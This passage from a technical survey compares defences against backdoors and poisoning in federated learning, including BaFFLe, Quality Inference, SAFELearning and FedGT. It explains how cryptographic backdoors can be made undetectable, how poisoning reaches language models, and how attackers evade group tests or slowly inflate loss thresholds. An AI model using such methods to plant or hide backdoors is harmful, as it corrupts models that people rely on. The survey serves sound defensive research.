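So 98 per cent of the alarms are false. Since the clients already catch every attack, better detection can't improve this figure. The false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.1 per cent for half of the alarms to be genuine. The problem doesn't show up in the BaFFLe experiments because three of the 30 rounds in which the clients were checking contained an attack. When one round in ten is poisoned, 69 per cent of alarms are genuine at the same false alarm rate.

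*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes this effect for software that searches computer logs for intruders. In its example, a site logs a million records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even if the software catches all 20, it must misjudge no more than about one harmless record in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. Axelsson expected security officers to stop caring about alarms by the time only 2 per cent were genuine, the figure in the calculation above.

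When BaFFLe raises an alarm, the server discards the round, so no officer has to respond. Discarding a round wastes the work of the clients who trained in it. *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization* (2019) reports that a next-word model for phone keyboards took 3,000 rounds and four to five days to train. At a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the server would need about 158 extra rounds to accept 3,000, which adds five or six hours. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* gives typical upper figures of 5,000 devices per round and 10,000 rounds. At the same false alarm rate, a job of that size would discard 2.5 million honest contributions.

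Many operators can tolerate that, but the losses probably don't affect all clients equally. The test flags unusual changes, and an honest round is most likely to cause one when it includes many clients with rare data. Discarding these rounds could make the model worse for the people it already serves badly.

Selected clients need the history of earlier models in every round, whether or not there is an alarm. In the experiments, this history was about 200 MB per selected client, which Andreina and colleagues say compression could reduce to 20 MB. They note that a client selected again within 20 rounds needs to download only the newer models. With 100 clients this happens often, but a phone that is one of millions will usually have to download the whole history.

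False alarms become more serious if the operator wants to punish someone. The operator can't tell from an alarm which of the ten contributors sent the bad update. In the example with 1,000 rounds, the 51 alarms cover about 510 contributions, only one of them malicious. Because the operator can't identify the attacker, the attacker remains among the clients and can try again. If the validating clients miss one attack in 20, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one backdoor through.

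### Later tests of the combined model

*Fast, Private, and Protected* (Assumpcao and Villas, 2025) replaces the vote with an average. Selected clients report the model's loss, a measure of its error, on their own data. If the average loss rises above 1.25 times the last approved value, the server returns to the last approved model. In a test in which one of 12 clients sent random noise, the model reached an accuracy near 80 per cent, about the same as without an attack, while plain averaging failed completely.

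The attacks in these experiments damage the whole model, whereas a backdoor that leaves ordinary predictions unchanged would hardly affect the average loss. Averaging also gives a dishonest client more power than voting does. Nine clients report their losses in each round, and one of them can force the server to discard a good model by claiming 3.25 times the true loss. Since every approved loss becomes the new reference, an attacker who raises the loss by 20 per cent per round could double it in four rounds without triggering an alarm.

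Assumpcao and Villas also try to address the problem that a rejected round doesn't show which client was responsible. After a rejected round, the server multiplies the reputation of everyone who trained in it by 0.85, so they are less likely to be selected again. After an approved round, it multiplies their reputation by 1.2, up to a maximum of 1. Honest clients soon recover, but so does an attacker who behaves well every other round it trains in, because 0.85 × 1.2 is slightly more than 1.

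*SecureDrive-FL* (2026), a system for training driver-monitoring models, uses a simpler rule against message tampering. The server discards a round if the loss is more than three standard deviations from its mean. If losses were normally distributed around a stable mean, this would cause about 2.7 false alarms per 1,000 honest rounds. But the loss should fall during training, so its mean changes.

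One way to deal with a model that changes as it trains is to compare it with others at the same stage of training. In *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (2026), the server trains several models side by side and assigns a random subset of clients to each in every round. It then looks for a model whose parameters or losses drift away from the others. This comparison doesn't require a clean history, but it divides the clients' work among several models.

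Clients can also test the combined model to check on the server. *Poison to Detect* (2025) has a client plant a harmless backdoor and see whether it survives the averaging. If the backdoor still works well in the returned model, the server may have given that client's update too much weight. The client sets its threshold at the 95th percentile of results from honest rounds, so the false alarm rate is about 5 per cent. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) considers a server that plants a backdoor just before releasing the final model. It evaluates a check in which clients compare the size of the last change to the model with the sizes of earlier changes.

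### Backdoors that no test can find

All these tests look for a visible trace of manipulation. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a backdoor need not leave one. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company delivers an accurate model but can get any rejected application approved by changing a few insignificant digits in it.

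Their first construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature for a given message, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The company adds a check to the model that treats one part of every application as a message and another part as its signature. The model changes its answer if the signature is valid and otherwise behaves exactly like the original. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the two models differ.

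The proof works for any kind of model. It assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and that the bank's computing time is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. It also assumes that the bank can only feed inputs to the model and observe the answers. If the bank could read the model's parameters, it might notice the signature check, but it still couldn't trigger the backdoor.

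The second construction withstands inspection of the parameters and the training data, but it covers only certain simple networks with one hidden layer, whose weights the company draws at random and never trains. The distribution of these weights contains a secret direction, and adding that direction to an input flips the answer. Telling these weights from properly random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. Depending on the type of network, the problem is about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or about finding a hidden cluster in a random graph.

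BaFFLe's high detection rates are consistent with these results. Andreina and colleagues tested backdoors that an attacker had trained into the model with examples, and this training disturbed the model's other answers enough for clients to notice. Goldwasser and colleagues show that signature backdoors cause no such disturbance. Their proof applies to BaFFLe's clients, who judge a model only by its answers. If an attacker managed to plant a signature backdoor without changing anything else, the clients' error rates would look normal.

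Planting such a backdoor is harder for a client than for the company in the example, which controls all of the training. A client can change only the parameters of a network whose structure the server has fixed, and the server mixes that change with honest updates. The second construction also requires control over the random starting weights, which the server normally chooses. However, a signature backdoor might survive later training, since Goldwasser and colleagues show that such backdoors can. Model replacement also gives a single client considerable control over the parameters if nobody limits the size of updates. Neither paper tests whether a client could plant a signature backdoor this way.

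An attacker who can only poison training data has fewer ways to hide a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that such attacks would remain detectable. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related result about the rule that decides which inputs trigger a backdoor. If this rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, training has to learn it from those examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same training, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

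Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker could install the secret rule and the defender could reconstruct it when the rule was easy to learn, but neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard. The proof is about reconstructing the rule from examples of inputs that do and don't trigger it, and BaFFLe's voting clients have no examples of triggering inputs. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who edit the parameters directly.

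## Quality Inference: tracing bad contributors across rounds

When BaFFLe's clients reject a model, any of the ten clients who trained in that round could be responsible. But the server knows which ten they were, and the next bad round will probably involve a different ten. *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (Pejó, Tótth and Biczók, 2020) uses the overlaps between the groups from different rounds to rank clients by the quality of their data without seeing any client's update. The server needs only a record of who took part in each round and a set of labelled test examples to measure how much each round improved the model.

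### Working back from sums to clients

Suppose that each client has a fixed quality and that a round's score is the sum of its participants' qualities. Three clients take part in pairs. Clients 1 and 2 together score 2, clients 2 and 3 score 0, and clients 1 and 3 also score 0:

u₁ + u₂ = 2

u₂ + u₃ = 0

u₁ + u₃ = 0

Each client appears in two of the three equations, so adding the equations gives twice the total quality, and the total is 1. Subtracting the combined 2 for clients 1 and 2 leaves −1 for client 3. The same method gives 1 for each of the others. Neither round that scored 0 is enough on its own to show which client in the pair was to blame.

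For any number of clients, we can write the equations as Au = v. The table A has a row for each round and a column for each client, with a 1 where the client took part and a 0 elsewhere. The list u holds the unknown qualities and v the scores. Many lists of qualities fit the scores when there are fewer rounds than clients, but enough rounds with enough variety in who takes part leave only one. If every client takes part in every round, all the rows are identical and more rounds don't narrow the possibilities.

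In practice the scores are noisy, because training involves chance and a client's updates vary. If each score has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, the estimate for client 3 has an error of about 0.87σ. If each pair takes part 25 times, the error shrinks to 0.17σ. The usual way to combine so many rounds is least squares, which chooses the qualities whose predicted scores come closest to the actual ones:

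u = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀv

This works if the errors average out to zero. In training they don't, because a model improves quickly at first and slowly later, whoever takes part. Suppose the three clients are equally good, and the three rounds raise accuracy by 10, 4 and 1 points, with the gains shrinking only because learning slows down. Solving the equations with these scores gives qualities of 3.5, 6.5 and −2.5, so client 3 looks harmful because it missed the first round.

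The server could subtract the improvement it expects at each stage, but that expected improvement depends on the quality of the clients' data, which the server is trying to infer. Pejó and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem. Treating each round's expected improvement as another unknown wouldn't solve it, because there would always be more unknowns than equations.

### Three scoring rules

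Pejó and colleagues therefore replaced the equations with three simple rules, named after the western *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*:

- The Good: if a round improves the model more than the previous round did, every client in it gains a point.
- The Bad: if a round improves the model less than the following round does, every client in it loses a point.
- The Ugly: if a round makes the model worse, every client in it loses a point.

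Suppose accuracy rises by 3 points in the first round, 1 in the second and 2 in the third, then falls by 1 in the fourth. Clients in the second round lose one point from their scores, those in the third gain one, and those in the fourth lose one. For a client who took part in both the second and third rounds, those two changes cancel out.

Comparing neighbouring rounds avoids most of the trouble with the learning curve, because the expected improvement changes little from one round to the next. It normally shrinks, so if a round improves the model more than the one before it, either its clients were unusually good or the earlier round included bad clients and the later one repaired the damage. The rules can't distinguish these cases, so in both they reward the later round's clients and penalise the earlier round's. Over many rounds, random selection should spread the undeserved points evenly.

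### How well the ranking worked

The experiments used MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photos), each with two types of small neural network. Depending on the setup, the server selected 2 of 5, 5 of 25, or 10 of 100 clients in each round. Pejó and colleagues ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 100 rounds each time.

They divided the data evenly and then replaced some of the labels with random ones. The worst client had all its labels replaced and the best client none, with equal steps in between. With five clients, the shares were 100, 75, 50, 25 and 0 per cent. The true order was therefore known, and a rank correlation could measure how closely the scores reproduced it:

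r = 1 − 6Σd² / (N(N² − 1))

Here N is the number of clients and d is the difference between a client's true and inferred rank. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random guessing gives 0 on average. With five clients, swapping two neighbours in an otherwise correct ranking gives 0.9.

The correlation was positive in all 12 combinations, but it fell as the number of clients rose. Adjusting the rules, such as by ignoring the first few rounds or using the size of each improvement, made little difference. Leave-one-out compares the model with and without each client's update. It ranked the clients better, especially when there were many, but it needs the individual updates that secure aggregation hides.

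A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests why large groups are harder. Suppose the server selects b of N clients in each of I rounds, and that contributions vary independently with standard deviation s. A client whose contributions are worse by D shifts the sum of one round by D/(s√b) standard deviations. On average it takes part in Ib/N rounds, and over those rounds the evidence builds up to

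(D/s) × √(I/N)

The group size b cancels out, so the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of rounds to total clients. For D = s and 100 rounds, the evidence is 4.5 standard deviations with 5 clients, 2 with 25, and 1 with 100. Even these figures assume that the server knows the expected improvement, which it doesn't.

The outlook is much worse for phones. If a server selects 1,000 of ten million phones in each of 5,000 rounds, each phone takes part 0.5 times on average, which leaves no series of rounds from which to judge it.

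### Attackers and free-riders

Pejó and colleagues also tested whether the scores expose misbehaviour. In these experiments, all labels were correct. An attacker computed an honest update and sent its negative, while a free-rider sent zeros to get the model without contributing. The table shows how far a single cheater's final score was below the honest average, with ranges covering the four combinations of dataset and network:

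| Clients (selected per round) | Average rounds per client | Attacker's gap | Free-rider's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (2) | 40 | 23.0 to 27.4 | 9.4 to 20.5 |
| 25 (5) | 20 | 4.5 to 19.2 | 0.0 to 6.6 |
| 100 (10) | 10 | 1.4 to 5.7 | −2.4 to 4.3 |

With 100 clients, the free-rider scored higher than the average honest client in two of the four combinations. A zero update does no harm, so it is harder to notice than a reversed update.

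Some caution is needed with the absolute scores, because several of the published averages are below −10, which is impossible under exactly the rules described. Every round has the same number of participants, so points from the Good and the Bad rules cancel out across all clients. With 10 of 100 clients selected each round, the Ugly rule can lower the average client's score by at most 10 points in 100 rounds.

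In most settings the cheater ranked in the bottom part of the group. That is better than guessing, but a low rank doesn't prove that a client cheated, because someone ranks last even when every client is honest. An operator who excluded the lowest ten of 100 clients to catch one attacker would exclude at least nine honest clients. Pejó and colleagues set no threshold for calling a client malicious, so the method has no false alarm or missed detection rate to compare with BaFFLe's.

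The attacks were also easy to trace because the cheaters repeated them every time they took part. The model replacement attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues needs only one round, which would lower the attacker's score by at most two points. It might not lower the score at all, since a backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged triggers none of the rules. Uneven data could also lead to low scores for honest participants. A hospital with unusual patients, for example, may have correct data but improve accuracy on a general test set less than others do.

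### The same records expose honest clients

A server that can tell who sent bad updates can also tell which hospital labels its scans carelessly, which secure aggregation was supposed to hide. Pejó and colleagues call this leak "a bug, rather than a feature" and ask whether data protection law should cover such information. They suggest several remedies, most of which would also stop the server from tracing attackers. If all clients take part in every round, the scores can't distinguish between them, though this requires more communication. If a relay network hides who took part, the server has no record to compare with the scores. Adding random noise to the sums obscures the differences between rounds, but enough noise to protect a whole client makes the model much less accurate. Sending each new model only to the clients selected for the next round would stop the other clients from running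 the analysis, but not the server.

The leak can expose clients' whole models as well as their quality scores. In the three-client example, each score could instead be a sum of whole models. Güler and colleagues (2021) point out in *Securing Secure Aggregation* that three such rounds reveal every client's model if the models barely change between rounds, as happens late in training. They show that with random client selection, the number of rounds needed grows only in proportion to the number of clients.

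The proposed remedy is to restrict which clients can take part together. If clients 1 and 2 always join the same rounds, the server can learn the sum of their models but never either one alone. This also limits attack tracing, because evidence against client 1 applies equally to client 2. The restriction leaves fewer clients available in each round, which slows training.

Hiding the participation record may not be enough if other logs remain. In *Gradient Disaggregation*, Lam, Wei and colleagues (2021) reconstructed the record from the sums and the kind of usage statistics that operators collect to check that training doesn't drain batteries. Such a log might show that a phone trained three times in rounds 1 to 5 and twice in rounds 6 to 10. If each client sends the same update every time, only certain participation patterns are consistent with the sums. The attack searches for one that also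 matches the phone's counts. Once the whole record is known, least squares yields the individual updates.

The attack worked for up to 1,024 simulated clients whose updates never changed. Lam and colleagues assume the attacker can stop the server from changing the model for a while, which keeps real updates similar from round to round. With 100 clients training an image classifier over 200 rounds, they recovered the complete attendance record in most settings. They propose adding noise to the updates or usage statistics, or collecting fewer statistics, but note that this would make the system harder to manage.

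### Sharper ways to separate the clients

Test accuracy is a crude measure of an update, and recovering a million entries for every client invites errors in each entry. Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, instead estimate one or a few numbers per client. In every round, the server uses its own data to produce sample updates, some honest and some poisoned, and fits a linear formula that distinguishes them. Because the formula is linear, its value for a sum of updates equals the sum of its values for the individual updates. The server can therefore apply the formula to each summed update and solve for the clients' individual values.

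The new samples that the server makes from each round's model also show what honest and poisoned updates typically look like at that stage, which supplies the baseline that Quality Inference lacks. Kerkouche and colleagues steady the estimates when rounds are few or noisy by using ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large values to least squares. In the three-client example, a penalty equal to the sum of the squared qualities changes the estimates from 1, 1 and −1 to 0.6, 0.6 and −0.4. The new estimates are biased towards zero but vary less with the noise. The method then searches for the division into honest and malicious clients that best explains all the rounds together.

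The server needs data similar to the clients' and has to know which kind of attack to simulate. Kerkouche and colleagues target attackers who reverse their updates or train the model to make more mistakes. With a different set of samples, an operator can use the same procedure to identify which clients trained on a particular person's record.

Another improvement is to choose more informative comparisons than random selection provides. In *Detect & Score* (2025), Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejó concede that Quality Inference is not accurate enough at detecting misbehaviour, and they apply its rules to deliberately designed overlapping groups. They measured detection by the F1 score, which is 1 only if the method flags every attacker and no honest client. With three attackers among 15 clients and uneven CIFAR-10 data, combining 20 rounds gave an average F1 score of 0.87, compared with 0.67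 for the best single round. With one attacker, the scores were 0.72 and 0.50. They warn that combining groups from neighbouring rounds may weaken privacy late in training, when successive models are almost identical.

If all clients take part in every round, as hospitals in a small federation might, they can make the comparisons themselves. In *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczók and colleagues, 2026), each client subtracts its own update from the combined model and reports how well the rest performs on a shared test set. In the three-client example, client 3 would report a score of 2 for clients 1 and 2 together, and each of the others would report 0. These are the same three equations as before, but they all come from one round, so they aren't distorted as learning slows.

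Each client's score combines the other clients' reports with their measurements of how much the full model improves on their own update alone. In the example, the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which rank the clients correctly but make the harmful client look merely useless. In tests, the scores' rank correlations with a benchmark that uses individual updates were 0.89 to 0.95 with nine clients and 0.84 to 0.87 with 15. When one of nine clients trained on swapped labels and the data were otherwise even, that client received the lowest score almost as often as it did under the benchmark.

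All these tests assume that clients report honestly, but clients have a reason to cheat if scores decide who gets paid or excluded. Pejó, Biczók and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, found that malicious clients can poison their updates to raise their own contribution scores or lower those of others. In the scheme of Jaramillo Velez and colleagues, clients can't report on themselves, but they can still lower their rivals' scores by lying. One proposed countermeasure is to replace the sum of the reports with their median. This doesn't help in a federation of three, where each score depends on the reports of two clients, because the median of two numbers is their average.

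## SAFELearning and FedGT: comparing the sums of client groups

Quality Inference compares each round with its neighbours, and much of its error arises because a model learns faster in some rounds than in others. A server can avoid that problem by splitting the clients of a single round into groups and running secure aggregation inside each group. It can then compare several sums, all from clients that started from the same model. This gives clients less privacy, since each client's update is combined only with those of its group instead of with those of everyone in the round.

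SAFELearning divides clients into large, random groups, and the server discards the suspicious groups. FedGT, a later system for federations of organisations, uses small, overlapping groups so that the server can also work out which clients are probably to blame.

### Groups that nobody can choose

Zhang and colleagues designed SAFELearning against the model replacement attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, in which attackers enlarge their updates so that averaging doesn't dilute them away. With 1,000 clients and five attackers, each attacker has to multiply its change by about 200 if the server applies the full average. A group that contains such an attacker has a much larger sum than the others. Splitting the round's clients into 27 equal groups also reduces the dilution calculated earlier, because a lone attacker's change stands out √27, or about 5.2, times as clearly in its group's sum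 as in the total.

The comparison fails if attackers can spread themselves evenly. If 27 attackers knew the groups, they could put one attacker in each of the 27, and all the sums would look alike. If clients are assigned to groups at random, the probability of exactly one attacker per group is about three in 100 billion. The server must not choose the groups either, because it could place one victim among accomplices, subtract their updates from the group's sum and recover the victim's update.

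Clients and server therefore draw the groups together. The server picks a random number and sends out a commitment to it, which hides the number but prevents the server from changing it later. Each client then does the same with its own number. The server chooses the number of groups and commits to that choice too. The clients reveal their numbers only after this. A hash function, which turns any input into an unpredictable string of digits, gives each client an identity based on these numbers, and the order of the identities determines the groups. In a final step, the protocol derives each client's identity from everyone's except its own, so a client that colludes with the server can't search for a number that puts it in a chosen group.

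Clients still have to agree on masks with others in their group, and attackers could use this to learn who is in it. The server therefore scrambles the keys clients need to agree on masks, differently for every pair, before passing them on. Each client also shares masks with only a few neighbours. Two attackers who aren't neighbours therefore can't tell that they are in the same group.

### Showing only the leading digits

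Each update has two layers of masks. The masks within a group cancel when the server adds up that group, and the masks between groups cancel only when it adds up all the groups. In SAFELearning, the second layer covers only the lower digits, so the server can still see the upper digits of each group's sum. If it covered every digit, the server would learn nothing about any single group. In an invented example with four-digit sums and masks over the last two digits, honest groups with sums of 0041, 0058 and 0067 all appear as 00, apart from an occasional carry. A group with an attacker and a sum of 8955 appears as 89.

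The server measures how far the visible part of each group's model is from the current global model, then calculates the standard deviation of these distances. The limit is the average standard deviation of recent rounds multiplied by a tolerance, such as 1.2. While the standard deviation exceeds the limit, the server replaces the farthest group's model with the current global model, which reduces that group's distance to 0. For example, if the recent average is 0.5, the limit is 0.6. Four groups with distances of 0, 1, 1 and 9 have a standard deviation of 3.6, so the server replaces the fourth group's model. The standard deviation falls to 0.5 and the server stops.

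Zhang and colleagues argue that if the masks hide enough digits, the visible ones reveal no more about a client than the finished global model does. Their proof compares upper limits on the probability that a client's update lies far from the values visible to the server. Two probabilities can have the same upper limit and still differ, so the proof doesn't quite establish the claim.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, with data distributed unevenly among 1,000 clients in 27 groups of about 37, and the backdoors of Bagdasaryan and colleagues. The attackers acted either in the last round or in the five rounds before training converged. In most settings, the server detected the attack in every affected round, flagged groups that contained nearly all the attackers, and flagged no group made up only of honest clients. Neither the backdoor nor the defence affected the final model much.

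Five attackers who were active from the first round got past the defense only in the first few rounds, and later training erased their backdoor. When attackers outnumbered the groups, training stalled because most groups contained an attacker and the server kept replacing them. If attackers are placed at random, on average about ten of the 27 groups contain none when there are 27 attackers, and fewer than one does when there are 100.

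The system has two other limits. First, the server can identify the bad group but not the bad client, so it discards updates from about 36 honest clients to remove one attacker. Second, the test detects only oversized updates. Zhang and colleagues assume, based on a preliminary experiment, that attackers must enlarge their updates by some minimum amount to plant a backdoor, even if they spread the enlargement over several rounds. The attack on language models described earlier, in which clients train normally on examples of harmful compliance, needs no oversized update and would probably pass.

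### Group testing with five clients

FedGT borrows from group testing, which Robert Dorfman introduced in a 1943 paper on finding the defective members of a large population. To find one infected person among 100, a laboratory can mix the blood samples into ten pools of ten, test the pools, and then test the ten people in the positive pool individually. This takes 20 tests instead of 100.

Under secure aggregation the server can't take the second step, because testing one client would mean looking at that client's update. Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2023), in *FedGT*, let the groups overlap instead, so that the pattern of positive and negative groups points to individuals. The assignment matrix records who belongs to which group. Their example has five clients and two groups:

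| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Client 4 | Client 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second group | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The server runs secure aggregation in each group and tests each sum for signs of poisoning. Suppose the tests make no mistakes and only the first group tests positive. The second group's negative result clears clients 2, 3 and 5. At least one of clients 1 and 4 must be malicious, but the server can't tell which, because they belong to the same groups. If both groups test positive, the tests clear nobody, because client 2 could be the only attacker, or there could be one among clients 1 and 4 and another among clients 3 and 5.

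### How much privacy remains

Overlapping groups can reveal more than their size suggests, because the server can add and subtract their sums. Write c₁ to c₅ for the clients' models. If the server multiplies the first group's sum by a and the second's by b and adds them, it gets

a·c₁ + (a + b)·c₂ + b·c₃ + a·c₄ + b·c₅

With b = 0, this is a sum over clients 1, 2 and 4, and with a = 0 it is a sum over clients 2, 3 and 5. Subtracting one sum from the other removes client 2 but leaves a combination of the other four. Unless a and b are both zero, at least three clients always remain, so the privacy equals that of secure aggregation over three clients. Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that, in general, the level of privacy is the smallest number of clients left in any nonzero combination of the group sums. The three pairs in the Quality Inference example give no privacy, because their sums reveal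 every client's value.

A matrix should make the groups overlap in many different ways so that the server can identify attackers, but this conflicts with privacy, which requires that no combination of groups isolates a few clients. Both properties are well studied in the theory of error-correcting codes, so the server can search published codes for a matrix that meets a chosen level of privacy and tolerates as many attackers as possible. For 15 clients, Xhemrishi and colleagues use eight groups of four. This gives a privacy level of four, and with up to five attackers, the chance that every group contains an attacker is at most 20 per cent.

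Whether four clients are enough depends on the model. In the journal version of the paper, Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2025) cite an experiment in which summing more than one client's model was effective against attacks that reconstruct training data. But for networks with a certain first layer, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered nearly all images from the gradients of batches of up to 128. If four clients each send the gradient of a batch of 32 images, the sum is proportional to the gradient of a single batch of 128. The server could still recover images from that sum, though it wouldn't know which of the four clients each image came from.

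### Deciding whether a group is clean

FedGT works with any test that gives a yes or no for each group. The test that Xhemrishi and colleagues propose uses 100 labelled examples held by the server and plots each group on two coordinates. One is the accuracy of the group's combined model on those examples. The other is the group's position along the first principal component of the network's last-layer parameters, which is the direction in which those parameters differ most between groups. Groups with the same number of attackers tended to lie close together on this plot.

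The server then sorts the points into clusters with k-means, a standard method that assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre and then moves the centres, repeating until nothing changes. K-means needs the number of clusters in advance, so the server tries every number from one to five, because a group of four has five possible numbers of attackers, from zero to four. The server uses one measure of how well separated the clusters are to decide whether there is more than one, and a second measure to decide how many. It declares the cluster with the highest average accuracy clean and every other cluster contaminated.

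In the experiments with targeted attacks, the attackers relabelled one class as another. The test was easier because the server knew which class was under attack and measured accuracy on that class, using only the weights that feed into it. Xhemrishi and colleagues note that a server could monitor every class to find the one under attack. But with ten classes, that means ten comparisons, each of which can raise false alarms. A random set of 100 CIFAR-10 photos contains only about ten of any one class, so a single photo changes the measured accuracy for that class by about ten percentage points.

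### From groups to clients

To identify individual attackers, the server first estimates how many there are from the number of clean groups. In the five-client example, one group is clean. A single attacker would produce this result in four cases out of five, the exception being client 2. Two attackers would produce it in two cases out of ten, when they are clients 1 and 4 or clients 3 and 5. Zero attackers would leave two clean groups, and three or more would leave none. The most likely number is therefore one, or 20 per cent of the clients.

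The server also has to allow for mistaken tests. Xhemrishi and colleagues assume that each group's result is wrong with probability 0.05. For every client, the server calculates the likelihood ratio

L = log [ P(results if the client is honest) / P(results if the client is malicious) ]

A negative value points to a malicious client. The following figures, which are not in the paper, apply this to the five clients when only the first group tests positive:

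| Client | The results are ... | Probability that the client is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 3.9 times as likely if the client is malicious | 49% |
| 2 | 4.9 times as likely if the client is honest | 5% |
| 3 and 5 | 9.8 times as likely if the client is honest | 2.5% |

Client 2 is slightly more suspicious than clients 3 and 5, because it would explain the positive result if the negative one were a mistake.

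With more clients, the server can't list every possible set of attackers, as 15 clients already allow 32,768. Instead, it goes through the clients one by one and tracks only which groups contain an attacker so far. With eight groups, there are at most 256 combinations to track.

Xhemrishi and colleagues offer two rules for deciding which clients to flag. The counting rule flags as many clients as the estimated number of attackers, starting with the most suspicious. The threshold rule flags every client whose likelihood ratio falls below a limit, which the server sets in advance by simulation. In the example, the counting rule must choose between clients 1 and 4 and is wrong half the time if there is one attacker. The threshold rule can flag both, which catches the attacker but also excludes an honest client.

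The tie can also damage privacy. The proof above applies only to the group sums, but after the test the server also collects the sum of all clients it hasn't flagged. Suppose it flags only client 1 and the others send the same models again. The new sum covers clients 2, 3, 4 and 5. Subtracting the second group's sum, which covers clients 2, 3 and 5, leaves only client 4's model. The subtraction would be less exact if clients trained again before the final sum.

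### Experiments with 15 and 30 clients

Xhemrishi and colleagues tested FedGT with 15 clients, up to five of them malicious. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ISIC2019, a collection of skin images. They divided MNIST and CIFAR-10 evenly among the clients. The ISIC2019 split was more realistic, because each client had images from one of six imaging systems, and the clients differed in how many images they had and in their mix of diagnoses. The server ran the group test only once, in the first round for MNIST and in the fifth for the others.

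In the targeted attack, malicious clients relabelled ones as sevens, horses as deer, or melanomas as harmless moles. The attack's success is the share of test images from the first class that the final model assigns to the second. The comparison is with the geometric median, the point whose total distance to all clients' models is smallest. A distant model pulls it no harder than a nearby one, and the server can approximate it by repeated secure aggregation. The last column is for a server that knows the attackers and leaves them out. All figures are percentages:

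| Data and attackers | No defence | Geometric median | FedGT, counting rule | FedGT, threshold rule | Attackers known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 | 17.6 | 11.1 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 | 38.4 | 25.2 | 18.6 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| ISIC2019, 1 | 25.4 | 23.3 | 17.0 | 17.7 | 21.7 |
| ISIC2019, 3 | 30.5 | 29.3 | 18.7 | 19.1 | 21.3 |
| ISIC2019, 5 | 38.7 | 38.5 | 22.7 | 17.7 | 20.0 |

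On MNIST the attack did little harm. Even with five attackers and no defence, it succeeded on 3.2 per cent of images of the digit 1. The threshold rule reduced this to 0.07 per cent, the geometric median to 0.17 per cent and the counting rule to 1.5 per cent.

FedGT beat the geometric median in every row of the table, and by a wide margin with three or more attackers. The threshold rule was the most effective defence against five attackers, but it reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-10, overall accuracy fell from 78.1 per cent with no defence to 76.5 per cent with the threshold rule. On the skin images, accuracy averaged over the diagnoses fell from 60.3 to 54.9 per cent.

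The second attack was untargeted and changed every label to the next one. Here the geometric median did better, perhaps because training on such labels makes a malicious client's model very different from honest ones. With five attackers on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 49.1 per cent without a defence, 78.5 with the geometric median, 76.8 with the threshold rule and 71.7 with the counting rule. On the skin images the counting rule came out ahead, at 55.5 per cent compared with 52.3 for the geometric median. A single attacker barely lowered accuracy on any dataset, even without a defence; the damage came from much larger coalitions, up to a third of the members. This makes the results easier to reconcile with those of Shejwalkar and colleagues, who found that poisoned data had no effect in federations of organisations.

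FedGT also has less overhead than the geometric median. Its eight groups of four require 32 contributions, about twice as many as an ordinary round with 15 clients, but only in the round with the test. The geometric median requires about three times as much work as ordinary secure aggregation in every round. Over 30 rounds, FedGT takes about as much work as 32 ordinary rounds, and the geometric median about as much as 90. However, the geometric median keeps all 15 clients in every sum.

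In a test with 30 clients, six of them malicious, the server used 12 groups of six clients, which raised the privacy level to six. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the threshold rule came close to the result obtained when the attackers are known. It beat the geometric median against the targeted attack and matched it against the untargeted one.

Xhemrishi and colleagues later added a comparison with Multi-Krum, which keeps the updates that lie closest to their neighbours. They gave Multi-Krum the true number of attackers, which a real server wouldn't know. Multi-Krum did well on MNIST but did much worse than FedGT against the targeted attack on CIFAR-10.

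### How often it accuses the wrong client

In the targeted experiments, the group test was wrong for 5.4 per cent of groups on MNIST, 9.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 19.5 per cent on ISIC2019. If the errors on CIFAR-10 were independent, more than half of all runs would have a wrong result for at least one of the eight groups. In the untargeted experiments, the error rates were between 2.3 and 4.6 per cent.

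For individual clients, Xhemrishi and colleagues publish only the average of missed detections and false alarms. For targeted attacks, this average was 8.1 to 8.8 per cent with the counting rule and 10.5 to 19.8 per cent with the threshold rule. The highest figure was for the skin images. The paper divides both kinds of error by the total number of clients, so each score is only half the share of clients that the server misjudged. Among 15 clients, a score of 8.8 per cent means about 2.6 wrong verdicts, and 19.8 per cent means about six.

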